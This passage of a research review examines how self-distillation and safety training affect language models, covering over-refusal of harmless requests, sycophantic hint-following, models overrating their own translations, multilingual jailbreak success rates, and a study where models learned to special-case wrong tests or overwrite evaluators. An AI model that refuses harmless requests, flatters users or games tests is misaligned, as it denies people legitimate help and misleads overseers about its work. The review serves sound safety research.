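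The improvement was largely limited to the topic of the pairs. In a later comparison, adding verified answers to the harmless prompts in the pairs cut wrong refusals of harmless political prompts from 53.0% to 4.6%, but the model refused 13.2% of XSTest both before and after. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, wrong refusals on the political prompts fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, while XSTest refusals rose slightly, from 18.0% to 19.2%. Learning to distinguish a factual question about an election from a request for propaganda evidently doesn't teach a model to recognise harmless requests on other topics, such as how to kill a computer process.

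The third kind, harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words, targets this second problem directly. It sharply reduced refusals on XSTest. The paper's main text reports that unsafe responses also fell, but a figure caption reports that they rose from near zero. The caption is more plausible, since training on refusals alone had left almost no unsafe responses to remove.

The next table shows how much training on the harmless data reduced general safety. The trained models went through the data twelve times, and each figure is an average of two runs. "General unsafe responses" is the average over the three general safety tests.

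| Training data | Political persuasion refused | General unsafe responses | XSTest refused | Harmless political prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 26.3% | 2.0% | not reported |
| Refusals only, with retries | 83.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% | 63.6% |
| Single-attempt refusals and the model's own answers | 76.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% | 31.0% |
| Single-attempt refusals, a larger model's answers and matched pairs | 74.8% | 19.0% | 9.0% | 1.8% |

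With harmless data in the mix, the model still refused about three quarters of the political persuasion requests it was trained to refuse. But its rate of unsafe responses on general tests rose most of the way back to its starting level. The comparison isn't exact, because the model trained only on refusals also benefited from retries. Still, it supports Irpan and colleagues' expectation that harmless data reduces over-refusal, though some of the safety gain may be lost too. A developer who wants protection against other kinds of harm would probably need to include examples of them in the training data.

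### A teacher that refuses to explain how to clean a showerhead

If students simply inherited their teachers' over-refusal, *SafeSteer* should have produced a useless model. Its teacher is made by changing the model's activations instead of its prompt. The researchers ran the model on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions and used the difference in its activations to find a "refusal direction", d. They then added d to the activations entering one layer, at every token:

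h* = h + d

The altered model refuses almost everything. When asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, it replied that cleaning one was neither recommended nor safe. The table shows how often the models refused when given 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

| Model | Original | Altered teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.2% | 98.4% | 4.0% |
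| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4% | 96.5% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.1% | 100% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.6% | 100% | 1.2% |

A language model judged the teacher's responses, but the figures for the original models and students come from searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "illegal". That search can mistake an ordinary answer for a refusal, so the small increases in the Qwen students may not be real.

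The training procedure explains much of this result. The student trained only on 100 harmful prompts, so the teacher never had a chance to show it a refusal about showerheads. The loss was also very narrow. Ordinary reverse KL compares the student and teacher on every token in the vocabulary, but *SafeSteer* includes only a set S of 50 tokens:

loss at each position = Σ over v in S of p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

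where p is the student's probability and q the teacher's. To choose S, the researchers looked for tokens whose probability the refusal direction raised most consistently, including "Sorry" and "unethical". The loss does not directly compare the two models on the other tokens.

*SafeSteer* used harmless instructions to find the refusal direction and choose the 50 tokens, but not to train the student, so it is also a counterexample to the idea that training only on refusals always causes over-refusal. But it trained the student on only 25 batches of four prompts, compared with tens of thousands of examples in the political experiment. The original models were also already fairly safe, so the students had little to learn. Average attack success fell from 4.6% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and only from 3.8% to 3.5% in Llama-3-8B.

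The researchers did not test harmless requests that look harmful. This matters because the political model's failures appeared on just that kind of prompt. They also did not measure over-refusal after training with the full vocabulary. That measurement would have helped separate the effect of the narrow loss from that of the small dataset.

### Stronger refusal instructions

For harmful requests, Fu and colleagues told their teacher that its "only allowed action is to refuse", without offering even a safer or educational version of the answer. They separately instructed it to answer every harmless training prompt, which should protect the student from inheriting over-refusal.

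They also compared three refusal instructions with different teacher flip rates, meaning how often each instruction turns an unsafe response into a safe one. According to the paper's main text, instructions with higher flip rates made the student less harmful with no corresponding increase in over-refusal, but the detailed results in the appendix contradict the claim about over-refusal. In the table, "harmless requests refused" refers to WildBenign, the harmless part of WildJailbreak.

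| Model | Refusal instruction | Teacher flip rate | HarmBench requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Weakest | 11.0% | 73.0% | 0.3% |
| | Strongest | 77.5% | 5.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Weakest | 19.0% | 41.9% | 0.0% |
| | Strongest | 66.3% | 9.3% | 19.0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Weakest | 9.0% | 75.8% | 4.1% |
| | Strongest | 54.3% | 34.7% | 16.5% |

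XSTest refusals also rose, by 1.5 to 7 points. The increase on WildBenign appeared in all three models, but its size is uncertain. These runs used only 96 harmful prompts with 96 to 960 harmless ones, and the standard deviation across mixtures was 9 to 18 points for the strongest instruction.

It is hard to explain this over-refusal as something the student inherited from the teacher. The researchers changed the instruction the teacher saw with harmful requests, and the student became more likely to refuse harmless ones. A likely reason is that a stronger instruction makes the student more inclined to refuse harmful prompts, and some of that tendency carries over to harmless prompts that resemble them. Fu and colleagues found that the teacher and student disagree most over the first ten tokens of a response, particularly over openings such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", which also begin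 many ordinary answers.

Harmless training prompts can counteract the over-refusal a student inherits from its teacher, but only for the kinds of requests they cover. At the start of training, the student answers most of these prompts much as the teacher does, so they produce little correction. They produce more if the student becomes more likely to refuse them, but it could also become more likely to refuse other kinds of harmless requests, and no training example would correct that.

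The form of the loss also affects over-refusal. With forward KL, Qwen3-0.6B refused an average of 10.3% of harmless prompts across XSTest and WildBenign. It refused 8.5% with reverse KL and 6.4% with the equal mixture that Fu and colleagues adopted. Reverse KL should produce more refusals than forward KL under the averaging arithmetic described earlier, so averaging is probably not the main cause here. The average harmfulness rate rose as refusals fell, from 11.8% with forward KL to 13.6% with reverse KL and 15.4% with the mixture. The mixture may therefore have made the model less cautious without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

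### ThinkSafe compared with on-policy training

Fu and colleagues also retrained ThinkSafe, which uses fixed responses, under the same conditions as their on-policy method to compare the two. The table shows the share of harmless WildBenign requests refused.

| Model | Original | ThinkSafe | Fu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2% | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 7.6% | 20.8% |
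| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 14.9% | 11.3% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.5% | 27.0% | 8.7% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 0.5% | 14.6% | 8.1% |

On-policy training produced fewer wrong refusals in four of the five models but far more in Qwen3-1.7B. Both methods greatly increased over-refusal from its starting level, even though the training data for both included harmless data. Training on SafeChain's original responses, which a larger model wrote, left WildBenign refusals between 0.6% and 3.0%, but the resulting models also fulfilled many more harmful requests.

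XSTest alone would have missed most of this over-refusal. ThinkSafe-trained Qwen3-8B refused 1.3% of XSTest prompts, close to the original model's 1.1%, but 14.9% of WildBenign prompts. A model can learn to refuse harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, like those in WildBenign, without refusing more of the plain questions with alarming words in XSTest.

A combined score can also hide over-refusal. Fu and colleagues averaged three harmfulness tests with two over-refusal tests, so harmfulness counts for 60% of the result. On Qwen3-1.7B, their method outscored ThinkSafe 92.9 to 89.9, even though it refused nearly three times as many WildBenign requests.

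ThinkSafe can pass on the teacher's needless refusals. Its guard model rejects harmful text, and refusals of harmless requests contain none, so they can enter the training set as correct answers. The original models refused no more than 0.5% of WildBenign, so there were few such mistakes to copy. This filter would be much less suitable for a model that already refused too often.

### When a benign anchor isn't enough

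Akhondzadeh and colleagues include a "benign anchor" in their loss to keep the student close to its starting behaviour on harmless prompts. They trained Llama-3-8B for one round with and without it. The original model answered 80% of XSTest, and the trained model answered 75.6% with the anchor and none without it. A comparison model trained on fixed refusals answered 40.4% with its own version of the anchor and 1.2% without.

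The anchor was clearly necessary, but over more rounds it did not prevent a large increase in refusals:

| Model | Harmful requests broken by at least one attack | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after five rounds | 14% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, after seven rounds | 8% | 44.0% |

Standard tests of knowledge didn't reveal the damage. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed within 1.5 points of the original models.

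Qwen refused more often in all ten categories of XSTest, each of which has 25 harmless prompts. The largest increases were for definitions, from 0% to 92%, and for dangerous-sounding words in safe contexts, from 12% to 92%. Refusals also rose from 4% to 80% for harmless targets, and from 8% to 68% for words with two meanings, such as "kill" in "kill a process". Most of the refusals were indirect. When asked how to terminate a Python process, for example, the model called the request inappropriate and then gave the commands. Counting such responses as refusals overstates how often users go without an answer, but calling a harmless request inappropriate is still a fault.

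The choice of anchor prompts may be part of the reason. For Qwen, all came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations that probably contains few harmless requests with words like "kill" or "attack". For Llama, half of the 1,000 anchor prompts were harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Llama lost 36 points on XSTest and Qwen lost 53, but the two runs also differed in learning rate, number of rounds and whether the teacher had an instruction to refuse.

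The anchor's target could be another cause. Each student becomes the next teacher, so the anchor holds each new student close to the previous one. If the first round raises over-refusal from 20% to 24%, the anchor in the second round pulls the new student toward 24% and hinders a return to 20%. The second student then inherits wrong refusals that one-sided training created in the first round. Developers could avoid this by anchoring every round to the original model, even if they update the teacher for harmful requests. Akhondzadeh and colleagues did not test this variant.

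### Copying more helpful answers

Self-distillation can also reduce over-refusal. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) starts with sensitive prompts that models often refuse or answer with vague warnings. The model rewrites each prompt to bring out a legitimate need the user may have, following guidelines drawn partly from John Stuart Mill's principle that only harm to others justifies restricting someone. It then uses the rewritten prompt to revise its original response. A separate judge model compares the two responses, and the revised one enters the training set only if the judge rates it more helpful. The student learns to give the revised response to the original prompt.

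This filter removes the refusals that other pipelines let through. If the model refuses the rewritten prompt too, the judge is unlikely to rate that response as more helpful, so the filter will probably discard the example.

The quality of the targets depends on the model. On DoNotAnswer, a set of 939 prompts that a responsible model should not simply comply with, the judge preferred Qwen3.5-27B's improved responses 70.1% of the time and its original ones 3.7% of the time. For Mistral 7B, it preferred the improved responses only 22.9% of the time and the originals 55.2%. Manoranjan and colleagues found that Mistral 7B largely ignored the rewritten prompt. Only telling models to assume the user meant well had much less effect in most cases.

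The judge called the two responses equally harmless in at least 90% of comparisons for every model. In a sample of 50, it agreed with the majority of human raters on 75.5% of helpfulness comparisons and 81.6% of harmlessness comparisons. After fine-tuning, helpfulness improved for most model families while safety held steady. The results were competitive with those from training on a larger model's responses.

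*SHARD* has a potential flaw, which is that rewriting a prompt to assume good intent can change what the user asked for, so the student may learn to answer a different question. Answering a different question is often right when a request is dangerous, but a direct answer would serve the user better when a harmless request only looks dangerous.

### Separating inherited refusals from new ones

Comparing refusal rates before and after training gives an upper limit on how many refusals the trained model could have inherited from its teacher. If a model refused 40 harmless prompts before training and 170 afterwards, at most 40 of the 170 can be repeats. The table applies this calculation to the main experiments.

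| Experiment | Test | Refused before | Refused after | Largest possible share of repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan and colleagues, Gemma 2 27B | XSTest | 25.6% | 27.9% | 92% |
| Irpan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | XSTest | 10.5% | 22.1% | 47% |
| Akhondzadeh and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | XSTest | 20.0% | 55.6% | 36% |
| Akhondzadeh and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | XSTest | 16.0% | 68.0% | 24% |
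| Fu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | WildBenign | 0.5% | 11.3% | 4% |
| López-Ávila and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, refusals only | XSTest | 2.0% | 74.0% | 3% |

Nearly all of Gemma 2 27B's wrong refusals after training could be repeats of refusals it made before, but in the other five rows more than half must be new. None of these studies reports which prompts the model refused both before and after training, so the true share of repeats may be even lower.

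The calculation uses the original model without any special instruction as its baseline. This is the right choice for Irpan and colleagues, whose teacher was the original model with a plain prompt. In several of the other experiments, the teacher was instructed to refuse, and nobody reports how often it would have refused the test prompts. But the student's training data contained no refusals by that teacher of requests labelled harmless, so the teacher's behaviour on such requests could affect the student only indirectly.

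To establish what caused the new refusals, researchers have to change one part of the training and hold the rest fixed. Akhondzadeh and colleagues did this most clearly when they trained with and without the anchor of harmless data. They kept the teacher and the harmful requests the same, and answers to XSTest fell from 75.6% to zero without the anchor. The matched pairs of López-Ávila and colleagues provide similar evidence on a narrower topic. Fu and colleagues' comparison of three refusal instructions shows that over-refusal can grow when only the teacher's treatment of harmful requests changes.

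No study has isolated inheritance in the same way. Researchers could take two versions of a model that refuse harmful requests equally often but differ in over-refusal, for example 2% and 20%. Each version would teach a copy of the same student on the same mixture of prompts. If the student of the 20% teacher refused more harmless requests than the other student, and especially the ones its own teacher had refused, the difference would come from the teacher. Repeating the experiment without harmless prompts would test whether a teacher's over-refusal can spread when the student never sees an example of it. *SafeSteer* suggests it doesn't, at least after 100 prompts and on ordinary requests.

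## Biased judgements

A teacher can pass on wrong answers as well as wrong refusals. Wrong answers are easier to count because researchers can use questions with known solutions. To teach GPT-3.5-Turbo to ignore users' hints, Chua and colleagues trained it on answers it had given to neutrally worded questions. Those answers were right 91% of the time on the easiest of the four training sets and 59% on the hardest. Across all four, about 22% were wrong.

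The wrong targets did little visible damage. The table shows accuracy on questions from four other sets. The control model trained on neutral prompts with neutral answers.

| | Before training | Control | After consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 61.7% | 59.9% | 59.4% |
| Wrong hint | 48.0% | 50.2% | 59.0% |

After training, a wrong hint made almost no difference, but the model was no more accurate than it had originally been without hints. Its own answers were the only training targets, so it could not learn correct answers it did not already know.

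Resistance to hints partly carried over to eight other sources of bias, such as a misleading worked example. On average, these swayed the model 43% of the time before training and 27% afterwards, compared with 38% in the control. But when Chua and colleagues reworded a question without adding a hint, the model's answers to ten paraphrases varied slightly more than before training, as did the control's. The theory of how students correct their teachers depends on students treating paraphrases alike, and training against hints does not seem to teach this.

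Irpan and colleagues repeated the experiment on newer models. They added wrong hints to MMLU questions and measured how often each model resisted them, then measured its accuracy on the same questions without hints.

| Model | Hints resisted: before | Copying responses | Copying activations | MMLU accuracy: before | Copying responses | Copying activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
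| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Copying responses left MMLU accuracy unchanged or slightly higher in the Gemma models and about a point lower in Gemini. Accuracy also rose in three models that copied only activations on the prompt and never trained on an answer, so the gains don't necessarily mean that students corrected their teachers' mistakes. Irpan and colleagues suggest that copying activations may focus a model on the relevant facts or simply prepare it for multiple-choice questions.

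A less accurate teacher can do much more harm. Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% after it was trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's old answers. Chua and colleagues measured a similar accuracy, 67.9%, for GPT-3.5-Turbo itself on a small sample of MMLU questions. The match may be a coincidence, because Gemma 3 27B lost less than 2 points after training on the same answers.

### When the user is right

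Both studies tested their models only with wrong hints, which a model should always ignore. But users' hints are sometimes correct. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right without help. Wrong hints would make it abandon 210 of those correct answers, and correct hints would fix 150 of the 300 it gets wrong. Perfect consistency training would make it give its unaided answer whether the hint was right or wrong.

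| Hint on every question | Right before training | Right after perfect consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 700 |
| Wrong | 490 | 700 |
| Correct | 850 | 700 |

After training, the model still gets the same 300 questions wrong, and users can no longer correct it on any of them. If a share c of the hints is correct, and users are equally likely to be right whether or not the model misses the question, the untrained model gets 490 + 360c questions right. Training therefore lowers accuracy when more than 58% of hints are correct. A test that uses only wrong hints can't detect this loss because c is zero.

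In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran the missing test on two small models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared four methods. One copies responses, another copies activations, and a third matches the model's attention, which determines how much it draws on each part of the prompt. The fourth, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the hinted answer about as often with the hint as without it.

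The next table covers questions that the models got wrong without help, both before and after training. It shows how often they gave the hinted answer when the hint came before the answer options.

| Training method | Gemma, correct hint | Gemma, wrong hint | Llama, correct hint | Llama, wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying responses | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Copying activations | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
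| Matching attention | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Rate matching | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |
| Copying responses, using true labels | 61% → 21% | 58% → 11% | 63% → 37% | 55% → 25% |

Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The training data helps to explain why. Of 1,213 training questions, 239 came with a correct hint, and Gemma's unaided answer disagreed with the hint on 144 of these. In each of those cases, training Gemma to copy responses taught it to reject the right answer in favour of its own wrong one. Llama had 114 such cases.

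The last row shows an attempt to remove those targets. Gupta and colleagues kept the model's answer if it was right, replaced it if it was wrong and the hint was correct, and dropped the question otherwise. This preserved more of the influence of correct hints but also made the models follow more wrong ones. The averaging argument from the section on privileged information may explain this. The true label determines whether the target follows the hint, but the student doesn't see the label and can't tell correct hints from wrong ones on questions it can't answer. A model could still do better by keeping the answers it is sure of and relying on hints when it is unsure. The true-label targets did not clearly teach this either.

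The protection against wrong hints also depended on where they appeared. In training, every hint came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the hint to the end of the prompt, copying activations and matching attention removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. Training with hints in several positions improved protection against wrong hints at the end of the prompt, but correct hints still lost as much influence as wrong ones.

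These models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, so larger models that reason at length might behave differently. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tested two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Their source context was a neutral question, and many of their target prompts included an instruction to please a user who held a false belief. Copying neutral answers removed almost all the false agreement. But the models also stopped following harmless instructions in the same part of the prompt and stopped keeping secrets when asked to. According to Gupta and colleagues, the models also agreed less often with users who suggested the correct answer.

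Tang and Khanna call this "context blindness". The target was written without the added context, so it teaches the model to reason as though the context were absent. This isn't a copied mistake, because they kept these false-belief examples only if the neutral answer was correct. Their remedy starts the model's reasoning with a short passage in which it mentions the instruction and the user's belief, then decides to answer on the merits. They also train on harmless instructions that the model should follow. False statements fell from 50–67% to 1.0–2.5%, and the models followed harmless instructions about as well as before. The remedy still relies on a correct neutral answer, so it would not help with the 300 questions that the model in the example gets wrong.

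Resistance to users' claims seems to come with less openness to correction, even without consistency training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models accept users' claims with how often they accept useful new information. The two rates rose and fell together across models and across simple remedies for sycophancy, with a correlation of 0.90 for open-weight models. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) finds a similar trade-off and traces both behaviours to overlapping parts of the network, though the overlap varies between models and tasks. The trade-off may be avoidable. Gupta and colleagues point to *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and made half of the hints correct. The trained models still performed well when the hint was right. However, the method requires known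 answers, a requirement that consistency training was meant to avoid.

Sycophancy tests should therefore include users who are right, as Africa and Mani planned in their evaluation of models with planted flaws. The most informative questions are those the model gets wrong on its own, because a correct hint from the user can improve only those answers.

### Models that grade their own work

Some self-distillation methods ask the model to revise or score its own responses before training on them. If it overrates its own work, the training data will contain its weaker responses labelled as its best. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured this tendency, which they call self-bias, as

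bias = average over texts of (the model's score − the true score)

The main test was translation into English from languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. A perfect translation scores 0. Each minor error deducts 1 point and each major error 5, and the minimum score is −25. The model translated a sentence, listed the errors in its translation and revised it. It kept the revision only if it scored it higher than the previous version, and repeated the process ten times. A human rater then scored 50 translations from the start and end of the process for each of three models.

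| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human rater found no measurable improvement in any model's translations. In one example, the reference translation described four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were, but GPT-4 wrote that four rats without diabetes had developed it. GPT-4 first scored its translation −11, and so did the human rater. After two revisions that mostly changed the wording, GPT-4 gave the translation a perfect 0, while the human score was still −11.

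Bias also increased when a model chose the best of several translations by its own score, as in some self-training methods. For LLaMA2-7B, a small Meta model, bias rose from 8.8 with one translation to 20.9 when the model chose from 32.

Part of this increase would occur even if the model had no preference for its own writing. Suppose all the translations are equally good, and the judge is equally likely to overrate or underrate each one by 5 points. The average bias for a single translation is zero. But if the judge picks the highest-scoring of four, the chance that it overrated at least one is 15/16, so the average bias of the chosen translation is 4.4 points. Revision has a similar effect, because the model keeps a new version only when it scores higher than the old one.

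Xu and colleagues ran another test that avoids this problem. They took translations from a separate system and asked each model to rewrite them in its own style. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals. Rewriting lowered the quality, but the models rated the rewrites as better, so their bias rose. This suggests that models favour text in their own style, though they may also fail to detect when fluent rewriting changes the meaning. Having each model also score the others' rewrites would help separate these explanations.

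None of these experiments trained a model on the text it had chosen, so they show how bad targets could enter a training set but not how much a student would learn from them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, cite evidence from ordinary distillation that students can become more gender-biased than their teachers. They suggest that a student may overfit to the most common patterns in its teacher's text, including subtle biases.

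When a separate model that could see a correct translation listed the errors, self-bias fell and translations improved over successive rounds. Larger models were also less prone to self-bias. It levelled off after about five rounds in LLaMA2-70B but kept growing in smaller versions.

### Copying from English into other languages

Models often refuse a harmful request in English but fulfil it in a language less common in their training data. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the teacher receives the request in both English and the target language, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in the target language. The student receives only the target-language version and learns to match the token probabilities of the teacher, which stays frozen. Training uses harmful requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and needs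 no responses written by people or other models.

Qin and colleagues report that this made models safer than the alternatives they tested, including in languages absent from training. An average over languages can hide a decline in safety in one of them, just as average accuracy hid the groups whose accuracy pseudo-labels had lowered. Ordinary fine-tuning, one of the alternatives, lowered Qwen3-8B's average attack success rate from 21.7% to 17.1% but raised the rate in Javanese from 19.7% to 35.9%.

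This approach assumes that the model's judgement in English is right. If the model wrongly refuses in English to explain how to kill a computer process but would answer in Javanese, training could spread the refusal to Javanese. The same could happen with an expression that is harmless in Javanese but sounds threatening in English translation. All the training requests are harmful, so no harmless examples counteract such errors.

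The loss also gives more weight to the teacher's confident judgements. At each position, the weight before rescaling is

weight = (1 − H / log 32) · (1 − p(y*))

where H is the entropy of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, a measure of its uncertainty, y* is the most likely of them, and p(y*) is the probability that the student gives it. If the teacher is certain and the student gives its choice a probability of 10%, the weight is 0.9. If the teacher is split evenly between two tokens and the student gives y* 50%, the weight is 0.4. This focuses training on the words that decide whether the model refuses. But a teacher can be certain and wrong, and the student then learns most strongly from the teacher's most confident mistakes.

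Zhang and colleagues got a very different result. They collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three smaller models on these responses. They then tested the students on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages, some of which were not in the training data.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
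| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |

The increases in Gemma and Qwen persisted across repeated runs, but Llama's was not statistically significant. All three models also scored 5 to 8 percentage points lower on school mathematics.

A student that copied o1-mini perfectly would fulfil 3.1% of these requests, so copied mistakes can't account for most of Gemma's 21.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest the form of the refusals was partly responsible. They classed about a third of o1-mini's responses as "boundary" refusals, which discuss a sensitive topic carefully without giving harmful help. A small student might learn to engage with such topics without learning where to stop. Removing these responses lowered the attack success rate in two models. The researchers also suspect the narrow training made the students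 forget some of their earlier safety training.

The two multilingual studies used different losses, training prompts and amounts of training as well as different teachers, so they don't show whether models learn safety better from themselves than from another model.

The two studies report different baselines, although both tested Qwen3-8B on MultiJail with GPT-4o as the judge. Averaged over Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the attack success rate was about 46% in Qin and colleagues' study and 8% in Zhang and colleagues'. Most of the higher figure comes from Swahili, where the rate was 94.9%. One possible reason for the gap is that Zhang and colleagues had a separate category for invalid responses. If Qwen3-8B often writes nonsense in Swahili, they might have counted it as invalid, while Qin and colleagues counted it as unsafe.

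### Filters that share the teacher's mistakes

A guard model can remove bad responses before training, but not those it misclassifies as good. Suppose a teacher responds to 1,000 requests and gets 100 wrong, and the guard model also misclassifies 100 of the responses. The table shows what happens as more of the guard model's errors fall on the teacher's mistakes.

| Teacher's mistakes that the guard approves | Wrong responses kept | Right responses kept | Error rate in the training data |
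|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 (unrelated errors) | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 850 | 5.6% |
| 80 of 100 | 80 | 880 | 8.3% |
| 100 of 100 | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |

The guard is 90% accurate in every row, yet the filter removes most of the mistakes in the first row and none in the last. In general, if the teacher's error rate is e, and the guard approves a share s of wrong responses and rejects a share f of right ones, the error rate after filtering is

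e·s / (e·s + (1 − e)(1 − f))

This is lower than e only if s is less than 1 − f, so the guard must approve wrong responses less often than right ones. The number of rejected responses can be misleading. The guard rejects 180 responses in the first row and none in the last, and a developer could take the lack of rejections as evidence of an excellent teacher when the filter is actually useless.

The teacher and guard are more likely to make the same errors when they are the same model or learned from similar data. Evaluation has the same problem. Irpan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge responses in their jailbreak experiments, including responses from trained versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. Their own verdicts matched the judge's on 91% of 80 responses to harmful requests. But this check, like the one on refusals described earlier, used only prompts on which the judge had given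 different verdicts to two trained models, so it left out every prompt on which the judge had wrongly approved both models' responses.

Using several judges helps only if their errors differ. Qin and colleagues rescored their results with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 and found that the methods ranked consistently, which makes it less likely that GPT-4o's preferences had determined the order. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human judgements on 300 responses and found a discrepancy of 4.6%. But for less common languages, the human raters read machine translations and could have missed anything the translation system got wrong.

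A guard is most likely to catch the teacher's mistakes if it has information the teacher lacked, such as the correct translation in the self-refinement experiment or a checked answer to a factual question.

To test a guard, a developer could collect 100 of the teacher's responses that people have confirmed to be wrong and count how many the guard approves. If it approves 80 of them, the filter will leave most of the teacher's mistakes in the training data. The guard's accuracy on a general benchmark can't replace this test, because the benchmark may contain few of this teacher's mistakes.

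## Hidden flaws in data that looks clean

A guard model checks responses one at a time, so even one that judged every response correctly could miss a flaw that appears only when a student learns from many responses together. In 2025, for example, researchers trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, only on honest solutions to programming problems, and it became more likely to cheat on new problems.

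### Honest solutions that taught a model to cheat

Each problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a problem asked for a program that finds the smallest of three numbers, but one test listed 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails that test, so the only way to pass every test is to cheat by adding a special case that returns the wrong answer for those numbers.

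The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case, and warned that it would get no reward if it failed. It cheated in 28% of its responses, according to a language model judge. They sampled ten responses per problem to find honest ones and discarded any cheats that remained. They then checked by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed. The final set had 146 examples, each with reasoning followed by an honest program.

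They then trained on this set in two ways. The model cheated less on new problems than before when the training prompts kept the instruction to pass the tests, but significantly more when the prompts left it out, as in context distillation. Without the instruction, training on this set led to almost as much cheating as training only on cheats with the instruction kept in. That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because a model trained on cheats with the instruction present could learn to cheat mainly when told to. Training on cheats without the instruction had the largest effect.

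The reasoning in the examples suggests an explanation. Half of the responses mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. On the smallest-number problem, the model considered adding a condition to satisfy the wrong test, then wrote a correct program. But of ten examples chosen at random, the researchers classed seven as innocent, one as borderline and two as suspicious. Still, the filter had removed only the cheating, not the reasoning about how to cheat, and the student learned to reason that way without the instruction.

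Suppose a model reasons about beating the tests on 10% of problems and cheats on half of those, for a cheating rate of 5%. After training on honest examples full of such reasoning, it reasons this way on 50% of problems but cheats on only a fifth of them. Its cheating rate has doubled to 10%, even though it is now less likely to cheat when it reasons this way. If it had started out reasoning this way on 90% of problems and cheating on half of those, its cheating rate would have fallen from 45% to 10%.

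Results from larger OpenAI models are consistent with this. After training on GPT-4o-mini's honest responses without the instruction, GPT-4o cheated more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training, cheated less. All three still cheated more than they did after training with the instruction included.

Other researchers suggested that the judge might have missed more cheats, although the effect first appeared in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed. They also suggested that the filter might have favoured problems on which cheating is difficult, so the examples taught the model to discuss cheating wherever it couldn't cheat. Sampling ten responses per problem reduces this risk, because most problems then yield at least one honest response. The most useful missing control is a model trained on the programs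 without the reasoning. If the increase disappeared in that model, the reasoning would be the cause, and a developer could remove the increase by filtering the reasoning as well as the answers.

### Swapping the prompts

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, describes a method for training models when the reward is flawed. The model responds to prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains on the rewarded responses as though the prompts had permitted misbehaviour. This prevented models from learning to write for the grading criteria at the expense of quality, add special cases to pass incorrect tests, overwrite the function that evaluates their code, or flatter users.

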